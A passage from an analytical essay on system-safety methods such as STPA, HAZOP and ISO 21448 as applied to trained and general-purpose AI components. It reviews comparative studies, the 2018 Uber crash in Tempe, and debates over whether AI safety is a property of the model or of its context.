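This is good evidence that STPA can expose a real flaw that competent people missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. The HAZOP team may also have caught hazards that the STPA team would have missed, but engineers presumably fixed those, so they caused no accident to check against. A fairer comparison would include plants where STPA was used first and something still went wrong.

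This result comes from a single plant, and Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made. A team that lists 2,000 scenarios is more likely to include the one that later happens than a team that lists 50. Someone who knew about the fire could also have given the STPA team hints without meaning to while answering its questions. The researchers were not entirely independent, since one of them appears to be John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

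### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each group wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

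| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The researchers call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all correct answers that a method finds. But they had no list of correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so either no two methods led to the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures therefore show that students listed more requirements with STPA, but they don't measure how many each method missed.

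The share of types is more informative because a group can't raise it by repeating itself. But the researchers took their types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which probably favoured STPA.

STPA took 23 percent longer than FMEA, and its average of 116 minutes was so close to the two-hour limit that some students may have run out of time. Students still produced about 10 percent more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. Each method's figures come from only three group reports, so one unusually diligent group could have changed them a lot.

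Leveson complains that many published comparisons use very simple systems and compare beginners at STPA with experts in an older method. The Stuttgart experiment avoided the second problem, because only five students already knew anything about fault trees or FMEA. Of the systems they analysed, the train door was simple and the collision warning system less so. But the researchers had an interest in STPA, and one of the three people who tried out the experiment beforehand was developing software for it.

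Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards involving software, people and operations that the aviation industry's recommended process had left out. That result agrees with the fertiliser study, but it comes from a team that included Leveson, who invented STPA.

### Whether analysts agree

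If an analyst studies the same system twice and produces two different lists of hazards, at least one list must be incomplete or wrong. Psychologists call consistency between repeated analyses "reliability", a different meaning from the reliability of a component such as a valve. They use "validity" for how closely a list matches a reference list, usually one prepared by experts. An entry on both lists is a hit, one only on the reference list is a miss, and one only on the analyst's list is a false alarm.

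Human factors researchers have tested the consistency and validity of STPA and two other whole-system methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. They identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate consistency and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, has no clear advantage in consistency either. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found no meaningful difference in consistency between CAST and two alternatives when analysts repeated their own analyses. They concluded in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that researchers still have to show that such methods work.

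A low validity score can also mean that the experts' list has gaps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon asked an expert to examine the false alarms from people using Net-HARMS. Some of these may have been credible risks. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined lists were much better.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why combining lists helps. Suppose each analyst finds 40 percent of the hazards, and one analyst's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the others found it. Three analysts then all miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of the hazards, or about 22 percent, so together they find about 78 percent. If all three learned from the same teacher and overlook the same things, combining their lists helps much less, just as adding a second temperature channel with the same flaw does little for a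 reactor.

HAZOP results also depend on the analysts. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), a paper on process hazard analyses, reports that HAZOP teams can reach different results and make different recommendations even for nominally identical processes. This answers the complaint that STPA is uniquely subjective, but a company still needs to know how much its results will depend on whom it hires. Leveson prefers to compare expert teams, which makes sense for finding out what STPA can do at its best. But most companies that adopt it will start with beginners, and she agrees that researchers should test how well analysts perform after training.

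### Ranking, effort and completeness

Safety managers often object that STPA doesn't rank its results, since it produces no probabilities. An engineer can trace each scenario to a loss and deal with the worst losses first, but that doesn't help when 50 scenarios could all kill someone. Leveson replies that probabilities for design mistakes are mostly guesses. *PHAs at Identical Plants* gives her some support, since it lists differing estimates of likelihood among the reasons why HAZOP teams disagree.

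A company can also rank the hazards in a separate step. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest passing STPA's results to a tool that follows the car industry's ISO 26262 standard. The tool rates how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The ratings give managers an order of priority but bring back the kind of estimate Leveson distrusts.

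Effort is a more practical objection. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could require 320 loss scenarios:

20 control actions × 4 ways to be unsafe × 4 kinds of scenario = 320

This growth is proportional, so 40 control actions would give 640 scenarios, though they describe it as potentially exponential. Exponential growth comes from adding conditions to a context table. The total can still exceed 320, because one command may be dangerous in several contexts, as "open doors" was on the train.

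The evidence on how long STPA takes is mixed. The STPA team at the fertiliser plant was much faster than the HAZOP team, but the students were slower with STPA than with either alternative. Leveson says comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once people have training and experience. She says researchers still need to compare its costs with HAZOP's.

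No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete, whichever method produced it. Leveson and Thomas's proof covers the four ways in which a command can be unsafe, but analysts can't examine the commands of a controller missing from the drawing. Two teams working independently could at least estimate how many hazards they have missed from the overlap between their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

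Suppose team A finds 60 hazards and team B finds 50, with 30 on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards. If it is equally likely to find any hazard, its 50 are about half of the total, so the system has about 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 80 hazards, which leaves about 20 that neither has found. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss hazards that are hard for everyone to see. But a manager would still learn more from this estimate than from the length of either list.

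### Language models as analysts

Working through hundreds of similar entries is tedious, so several researchers have used language models to do it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the early results, which were poor. Diemert and Weber found that fewer than half of a model's outputs were correct, another group put the figure at about half, and Qi and colleagues concluded that the results were unreliable without human help.

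In the researchers' own system, people write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o then receives all of this, including an image of the drawing, and suggests 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at a time. An engineer deletes any that are invented or irrelevant and adds any that are missing. The researchers measured how many suggestions the engineer accepted and how well the model linked related entries, such as a hazard and its loss, and they report high accuracy.

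Those measures don't account for what the model missed. A model that suggested ten obvious dangers and missed all the difficult ones could have every suggestion accepted. The test case also came from the *STPA Handbook*, which anyone can download, so GPT-4o may have seen the example and its answers during training.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that guards against one kind of omission. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, a command and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a command because the list is long. However, the model also writes the control structure from a description of the system, and if it leaves out a controller there, the software creates no slots for that controller.

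The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself. Such a tool could, for example, cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a constraint too vague to test. To prevent such problems, the researchers derived 29 principles, 21 for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the software around the model. When they ran the tool on its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 26 of the 29 principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. In 20 adversarial tests, adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

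These results suggest that specific instructions improve how the tool behaves. They don't show how many of a brake's hazards it would find, because the scores measure adherence to the principles, not agreement with a list of known hazards. Recovering the principles is also easier than it sounds, because the researchers measured this with a program that searches the text for particular word patterns. They found the measure fragile, since an early jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

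Their attempts to compare different models' answers exposed a problem that also affects studies of human analysts. The first version of the software matched entries by their labels, and it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. The next version compared the words in each pair of entries, leaving out common ones such as "the":

similarity = words in both entries / distinct words in the two entries together

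The study counted two entries as a match if their word overlap was above 0.4. By this rule, "open doors while train moving" and "doors opened in motion" are different hazards, because they share only "doors" out of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.17. When the researchers instead used a program that compares meanings, the share of matching entries rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Human judges would recognise that the two descriptions mean the same thing, but they would still have to decide whether "doors open too early" is a separate hazard, and such decisions affect a study's agreement score.

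### Finding hazards and preventing accidents

The comparisons make it reasonable for a company to add STPA to the method it already uses, especially for a system with a lot of software or several controllers. They don't justify dropping the older method, which may still catch hazards that an STPA team would miss.

There is less evidence that STPA prevents accidents. Leveson writes that the STPA team's recommendations would have prevented the events at the fertiliser plant. This is plausible, since a valve that closed at the right moment would have removed one of the fire's causes. But managers would have had to accept the recommendation, engineers to install the cut-off correctly, and everyone to leave it enabled. Managers don't always act on such findings, as the audit at Bhopal showed.

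Leveson also points to the method's wide use in aviation, defence and the car industry, and says experience there shows that it is much more effective for complex systems full of software. Wide use is a sign that engineers find the method useful, but it is hard to infer anything from the accident record. Commercial aviation was already very safe with methods based on reliability, and companies that choose a new method may also be more careful in other ways.

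Researchers could run a better test by taking many similar projects that all use their industry's standard method and adding STPA to a randomly chosen half. They could then count the dangerous design flaws that engineers discover only during testing or operation, which are far more common than accidents. They would also have to record which recommendations each project carried out, to distinguish hazards the analysts missed from those managers chose to accept.

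## A learned component with a single task

A learned component is easiest to analyse when engineers train it for one job, such as spotting pedestrians for a car's braking program, inside a system they designed. It then belongs to a system with a known purpose, a boundary and a list of hazards, unlike a model with no fixed task.

### When behaviour comes from data

Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like as a pattern of bright and dark pixels, the way an engineer can write down what a water valve should do for every command it receives. Instead, people label thousands of images, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs mostly match the labels.

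This makes it hard to say what counts as a failure. If the specification is "detect every pedestrian", no trained model meets it. If it is "detect 99 percent of the pedestrians in the test images", a model can meet it and still miss the person in front of the car, and the usual definition would not count that miss as a failure.

Engineers can measure how often a model makes mistakes on images it did not see in training, but they usually can't say in advance which images it will get wrong. The error rate also depends on the mix of images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night, and that nine in ten test images show daylight:

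0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

The developer could accurately report a miss rate of about 1 percent, but a company that drives only at night would see a rate of 5 percent. A valve's reliability also depends on conditions, but an engineer knows enough chemistry to worry about acid. With a trained model, people may not suspect that a condition matters until the model has made mistakes under it.

It also matters whether the errors cluster. A car's camera might take ten pictures a second. If a model misses people at random in 1 percent of pictures, it will almost certainly detect a missed person in the next one. If another model misses people in long dark coats, it may miss the same person in every picture until the car hits them. Both models could have the same error rate in a test on separate photographs.

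### One error rate in two vehicles

Suppose engineers equip a car and a slow shuttle bus with the same model for detecting people in camera images. In 1 percent of encounters with someone in the road, the model never detects the person. The hazard is that the vehicle is heading for a person and can no longer stop in time.

The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and has no sensor besides its camera. The shuttle travels at 5 metres per second and also has a laser scanner that makes the shuttle brake for any solid object in its path. The scanner misses 1 percent of the people the camera model misses. Both vehicles take half a second to react and then slow down by 5 metres per second every second.

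stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

For the car, that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. For the shuttle, it is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 metres.

| | Car | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| People the camera model never sees | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| People both sensors miss | No second sensor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Distance needed to stop | 50 metres | 5 metres |
| Time left to notice someone 60 metres ahead | 0.5 seconds | 11 seconds |
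| How often the hazard occurs | More than 1 in 100 encounters | About 1 in 10,000 encounters |

The car's figure is higher than the model's error rate because detecting someone late is often as bad as not detecting them. The shuttle has time to recover from a late detection, but its figure would be worse if heavy rain disabled both sensors at once, as with the reactor's two temperature channels.

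A miss rate also doesn't account for how the rest of the program uses the model's output. Misclassifying a pedestrian as a cyclist harms nobody if the car brakes for both. A false alarm does little harm in a program that sorts photographs, but on a motorway it could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

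The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving program, which used radar, cameras and a laser scanner. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was night, but the street was lit. The program detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

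| Seconds before impact | Label | What the program predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
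| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the program plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the program recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The program sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph, and braked only after hitting the woman.

The program predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the program discarded the past positions, including the evidence that something was crossing the road. An object newly labelled "other" had no goal either, so the program treated it as standing still.

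### One second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They therefore designed the program to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take unusually hard braking. During that second, the program checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the program gave no warning that the second had begun. If the hardest braking the program allowed could still prevent a crash after the second was over, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, instead of braking hard to lessen the impact.

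The limits on braking probably mattered more than the pause. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph when the pause began. The program limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had braked at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Full braking would have removed most of its speed, since at the rate police measured on that road the car needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold.

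The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could do this, but it switched off whenever Uber's program was driving. Volvo and Uber set it up this way because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed as it approached her. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

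In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's program identified the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from what the two systems did after identifying it.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time.

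Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A simpler tablet had made recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the operator was using a phone.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. In its reviews during the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan, and the head of operations also acted as safety manager. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test.

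The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. Putting the operator first is defensible, since watching television at the wheel is much worse than ordinary inattention. But it is in some tension with the NTSB's own conclusion that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as the automation makes fewer mistakes. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. A company that relies on a person to watch such a system should expect their attention to drift.

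### The model's part in the crash

The program presumably used a trained model to label objects, while the rules about past positions and braking were ordinary design decisions. The labelling errors did matter, because if the program had labelled the woman a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross the car's path, even though it did not normally predict that people would cross there.

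However, the same wrong labels would have done much less harm in a program that kept a record of where she had been. Something that moves steadily across two lanes will probably enter the third, whatever its label. Driving more slowly or leaving the factory braking on would also have given the car a better chance of avoiding her. The NTSB similarly concluded that the danger from the program's known limitations depended on the protections around it.

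Uber also simulated the crash using software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The newer software both labelled her correctly and kept an object's past positions when its label changed, so the simulation can't show how much each improvement contributed.

Uber's program reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Like the reactor in Kletz's account, the car responded to a false reading as its designers had specified. The reactor's designers could have replaced a faulty gauge, but Uber's engineers had no equivalent part to replace, because a trained model occasionally produces wrong labels even when it is working normally.

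### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions, including broken hardware and programming faults. It assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when that assumption is wrong.

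The standard calls the underlying weaknesses *functional insufficiencies* and divides them into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the equipment can do, such as a camera that works poorly in fog. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in which such a weakness leads to a hazard.

In these terms, the triggering condition in Tempe was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. The rule that discarded past positions was an insufficiency of specification, and so was the failure to expect people to cross there. The standard also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, and one of its examples is a driver who stops paying attention to a partly automated car.

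ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, which would put them under the older standard. In practice, the two standards require different work from engineers. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, then change the design, restrict where or when people can use the function, or hand control to someone else. They evaluate known scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and keep watching for problems after the cars go on sale.

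Unknown scenarios are the hardest part. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company had no record of an earlier collision with a pedestrian in automated mode. A simple statistical rule is that after n trips without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (with 95 percent confidence).

3 / 50,000 = about 1 in 17,000 trips

Even this assumes that every trip was alike and used the same software. It also gives the program credit for crashes that operators prevented.

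ISO published the standard four years after the crash. The standard covers only series-production vehicles, so it would not strictly have applied to Uber's prototype. It also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

In December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) added guidance specifically for AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard. It deals with the risk that errors in an AI component's output lead to dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle, so it keeps the distinction between an error and a hazard. It also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety.

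ISO 21448 mentions machine learning mainly as one source of insufficiencies. The newer document describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A 2024 draft had chapters on choosing AI technologies and handling data, and guidance on measurements and thresholds. For a pedestrian detector, such an argument would have to address whether the training images show enough people at night or pushing bicycles. But the document doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, and they are the type of model most likely to be used for detecting pedestrians.

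Engineers have not settled on either text. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### STPA beyond vehicles

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems to see how much of the method they would have to change. The first, from a Dutch project, was a statistical model being developed to warn doctors that a premature baby might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second, from a Canadian project, was a program being developed to learn how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, without a human approving each dose. The third was a type of image generator that artists use to plan videos.

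Rismani carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the sepsis model, she relied mainly on a published paper and also met the model's developer. For the insulin program, she held monthly meetings with two researchers. Only the image generator analysis involved formal interviews and a workshop. There were eight interviews, and 15 people attended the workshop. The participants were developers and artists.

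The researchers kept all four steps of STPA but widened its scope. They counted reduced privacy, creativity and diversity as losses, along with injury and death. They also drew separate boundaries around data collection, model development and use, which gave nine control structures for the three systems. In many of these, the controllers are teams of people, and the dataset or model is the process they control.

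The sepsis model shows why the analysis should include the earlier stages. The model is supposed to raise the alarm before a doctor suspects an infection. One unsafe control action is for the data team to include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on these could score well in tests by detecting signs of that suspicion, but give no useful warning in a hospital. The cause would be hard to find by studying only the finished alarm.

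Drawing the control structure also raised the question of whether the alarm controlled the doctors. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm partly controls them, and a false alarm can lead directly to unnecessary tests.

Rismani and colleagues found three main types of unsafe control action: a controller that malfunctions, a poor design decision or misuse, and poor communication between teams. A common cause was missing feedback between the people who assembled a dataset and those who later trained a model on it. The researchers concluded that STPA needs only a few adaptations for AI and wrote a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft.

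The case studies show that an analyst can apply STPA to these systems, but not what share of the hazards it finds. The researchers had no independent list of hazards to compare with their own, and no other team analysed the same systems with another method. Some of the hazards they listed also resemble those from the older methods. One is that a model's output does not meet its performance requirements. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is only a possible cause of a hazard, because it describes one component.

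### What carries over to a trained component

An analyst can use most of STPA without looking inside a trained model. In the car's control loop, the trained model helps form the program's process model of the road. The process model may show a clear lane while someone is crossing it. That scenario is useful even if nobody can explain the mistake, because it leads engineers to ask about past positions, a second sensor, lower speeds and who else could brake.

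Uber's changes after the crash were mostly of this kind. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, put a second person back in the car, and limited tests to 25 mph. These changes protect pedestrians from many different labelling errors, including some that nobody has discovered.

The last step of STPA is harder, because the analyst has to explain why the program's estimate of the situation is wrong. An engineer who finds that a wheel sensor reads zero on ice understands the cause and can predict when it will happen again. With a trained model, the cause may be a combination of clothing, lighting and posture that nobody thought to test. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that developers control the training data and the model's design, but not what the model learns from them. An analyst who examines only the model therefore has little information for explaining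 its errors.

Engineers also need more statistics than Leveson's approach encourages. She prefers to judge risk by the strength of the controls, but engineers cannot choose a safe speed for the shuttle without knowing how often its camera model fails to detect people, in which conditions, and for how long at a time. If their design assumes occasional errors, they also have to specify how many it can tolerate.

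Those figures can change whenever developers retrain the model. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but more with people pushing bicycles, and its stated task and reported accuracy would not show this. Shell had a similar problem at Moerdijk, where its supplier's new pellets met the old specification but reacted differently. A carmaker would have to test each new version in every triggering condition it knows about, then check whether the second sensor and the brakes can still compensate for the remaining errors.

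## A component with no fixed purpose

A valve's maker cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant it will go into. The developer of a general-purpose model knows even less about how its product will be used. One customer may use the model to answer questions about parcels, another to summarise medical records, and a third to write and run programs on a company's servers. Each customer adds its own scaffold, which the developer may never see.

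If the valve argument holds here too, no developer can call such a model safe, and testing it before release is of limited use. Developers still spend heavily on these tests. Some of the disagreement about whether they should arises because people use "safe" to make several different claims.

### The case for judging each deployment

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety make no sense without a specified context. They write mainly about misuse, and their clearest example is a phishing email. It might tell someone that a deadline is close and that they must click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model writing the email never receives as input. A developer could stop this misuse by training the model to refuse to write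 any emails, but it would then refuse honest customers too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

How well this argument works depends on how much of the task the model is given. A request for a single email reveals very little, but an agent asked to run a whole phishing campaign must also build the fake login page, which is evidence of the email's purpose. An attacker can hide that evidence again by giving the email to one agent and the page to another.

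Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. They still think it's worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nudes, because this hinders honest users much less than refusing all requests for emails would. So even by their account, refusing can be a good idea when a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

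Roel Dobbe, a control engineer at Delft University of Technology, had drawn a similar conclusion from Leveson's book. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe. He gives the example of programs that forecast crime. Developers have proposed correcting the forecasts for bias, but police who already make more arrests in some neighbourhoods may continue to do so, and the records of those arrests can then become training data for the next version. He returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

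The examples in Dobbe's 2022 chapter include a Tesla that drove into a lorry and Dutch software for detecting benefit fraud. Each of these systems had a known task. The examples are good evidence that repairing the model may not repair the system, but they don't show how to analyse a model with thousands of uses.

Companies that build automated cars describe an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that general-purpose models have no such description, which makes their risks "intractable" to evaluate. Aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft, and no industry has a standard way of approving a "generic" vehicle for every kind of travel. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment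 for each intended use. Her sample list has 17 fields of use, from the arts to defence, and each could contain hundreds of products.

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She classes alignment as a requirement because it describes what people want the system to do. A system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone, just as a reliable train door can.

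### What STPA can no longer assume

An analyst who applied STPA to the train door knew what the door was for, where the system's boundary was and which commands the controller could give. With a general-purpose model, each of these is a problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most risk management standards for AI predate such models and assume a narrow task. The usual first step is to define a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundary.

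Analysts use a system's intended function to tell hazards from ordinary operation. A train's movement is ordinary operation because trains are meant to move. But a thief and a firm paying for a security test both want a model to find a way into a company's network, so an analyst can't decide whether to list that result as a hazard without knowing who is using the model and whether they have permission.

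Leveson and Thomas advised drawing a system's boundary to include whatever its designers can influence. An AI developer can influence the model's training, the filters on its output and who gets an account, while a customer can influence the instructions, the tools and what employees do with the results. Neither controls everything, so a hazard could come from combining a change in training that is harmless in most products with a tool that is harmless with most models. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it loses control over the filters and accounts too.

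The door controller had four commands. A language model produces text, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and parts of words. Even a command only ten pieces long could take this many forms:

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

Nobody can examine these one at a time, but a scaffold can shorten the list. If an online shop lets a model only look up an order, refund up to €50, or pass the customer to an employee, an analyst can ask when taking or not taking each action would be dangerous. Refunding an order that the customer never placed loses money. Failing to pass on a customer who reports a smoking battery could lead to a death. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an even simpler system, which can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however capable the model inside it is.

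If the shop adds a tool that runs any program the model writes, the list of commands becomes too long again. The analyst may still be able to list what the computer allows a program to do, such as reading a folder, deleting a file or connecting to an outside address. The analyst can then assume that the model will at some point do each of these at a bad moment. This works if the permissions are narrow, but if the program can reach the whole internet, "connect to an outside address" covers everything from checking the weather to attacking a hospital.

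STPA can therefore still handle many products built on a general-purpose model, as the valve argument suggests, although it has little to work with when the model is the whole system. Its practical weakness is that someone has to analyze every product, and a small company is unlikely to employ anyone who can.

### Removing a hazard at its source

Safety engineers have also long changed the component itself. Chlorine is poisonous whether it is in a waterworks, a paper mill or a lorry. Strictly speaking, the hazard is a release of chlorine near people, which depends on the plant. But a chemist who has never seen the plant can predict that storing tonnes of chlorine will create that hazard almost anywhere.

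Kletz, who reported the overheated reactor, argued from the 1970s that chemical companies should first try to use less of a dangerous substance or replace it with something milder. He called this *inherently safer design*, and summed it up as "What you don't have, can't leak". Bhopal later became one of his main examples. The plant made methyl isocyanate as an intermediate to be turned into something else, and storing it was convenient but not essential. The plant's refrigeration, alarms and gas scrubber protected people only while somebody paid to keep them working, and a plant without a large stock would have depended on them much less. Inherently safer design is therefore a defence against drift, because its protection doesn't rely on equipment that managers under financial pressure can switch off.

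MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard, has a similar order of preference, which starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with relying on people to follow procedures. The examples below apply its five ranks to a toxic gas and to a model that could write programs for attacking computers.

| Order of preference | Toxic gas | Attack programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Use a process that doesn't need the gas | Use a model that never learned to write them |
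| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | Store less gas | Train the model to refuse |
| 3. Add safety devices | Gas scrubber | Filter that blocks dangerous output |
| 4. Add warnings | Gas alarm | Alert to the developer's security staff |
| 5. Rely on procedures, training and protective equipment | Masks and evacuation drills | Rules that customers must accept |

Training a model to refuse belongs in the second row because the model keeps the ability to do what it refuses, just as a plant that locks its chlorine tank still has the chlorine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that adversaries can easily get past such training.

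Khlaaf recommends basing AI risk assessments on this same military standard, but judging each use separately. The two are compatible because the standard ranks kinds of repair without requiring that a particular component be repaired. For example, a company that runs an agent on a computer with no network connection eliminates the hazard of the agent attacking other firms over the network, without changing the model. Changing the model instead requires a further reason, such as the number of customers who would otherwise have to make the same repair.

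Removal also works best when people can do without the dangerous thing. The Bhopal plant could have managed without its large stock of methyl isocyanate, but a company that makes chlorine will always have some on site. A model needs much of the same knowledge to break into a program as to find and repair the program's faults, so a developer who removes the first ability may also remove the second.

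Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings. He rightly considers blanket statements for either side unhelpful, but his claim is about where people should work on safety, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety depends on. Both claims can be true. For example, whether chlorine poisons anyone depends on the plant, but replacing the chlorine may still be the best way to prevent poisoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest.

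### Four claims about a model

Let M be a model and c a context, which includes the scaffold, the users, the connected equipment and any defences. H(M, c) is true if putting M in context c leads to a hazard. Can(M, c, X) is true if the model can do some task X there, such as break into a well-defended network. People who argue about whether a model is safe may have any of these claims in mind:

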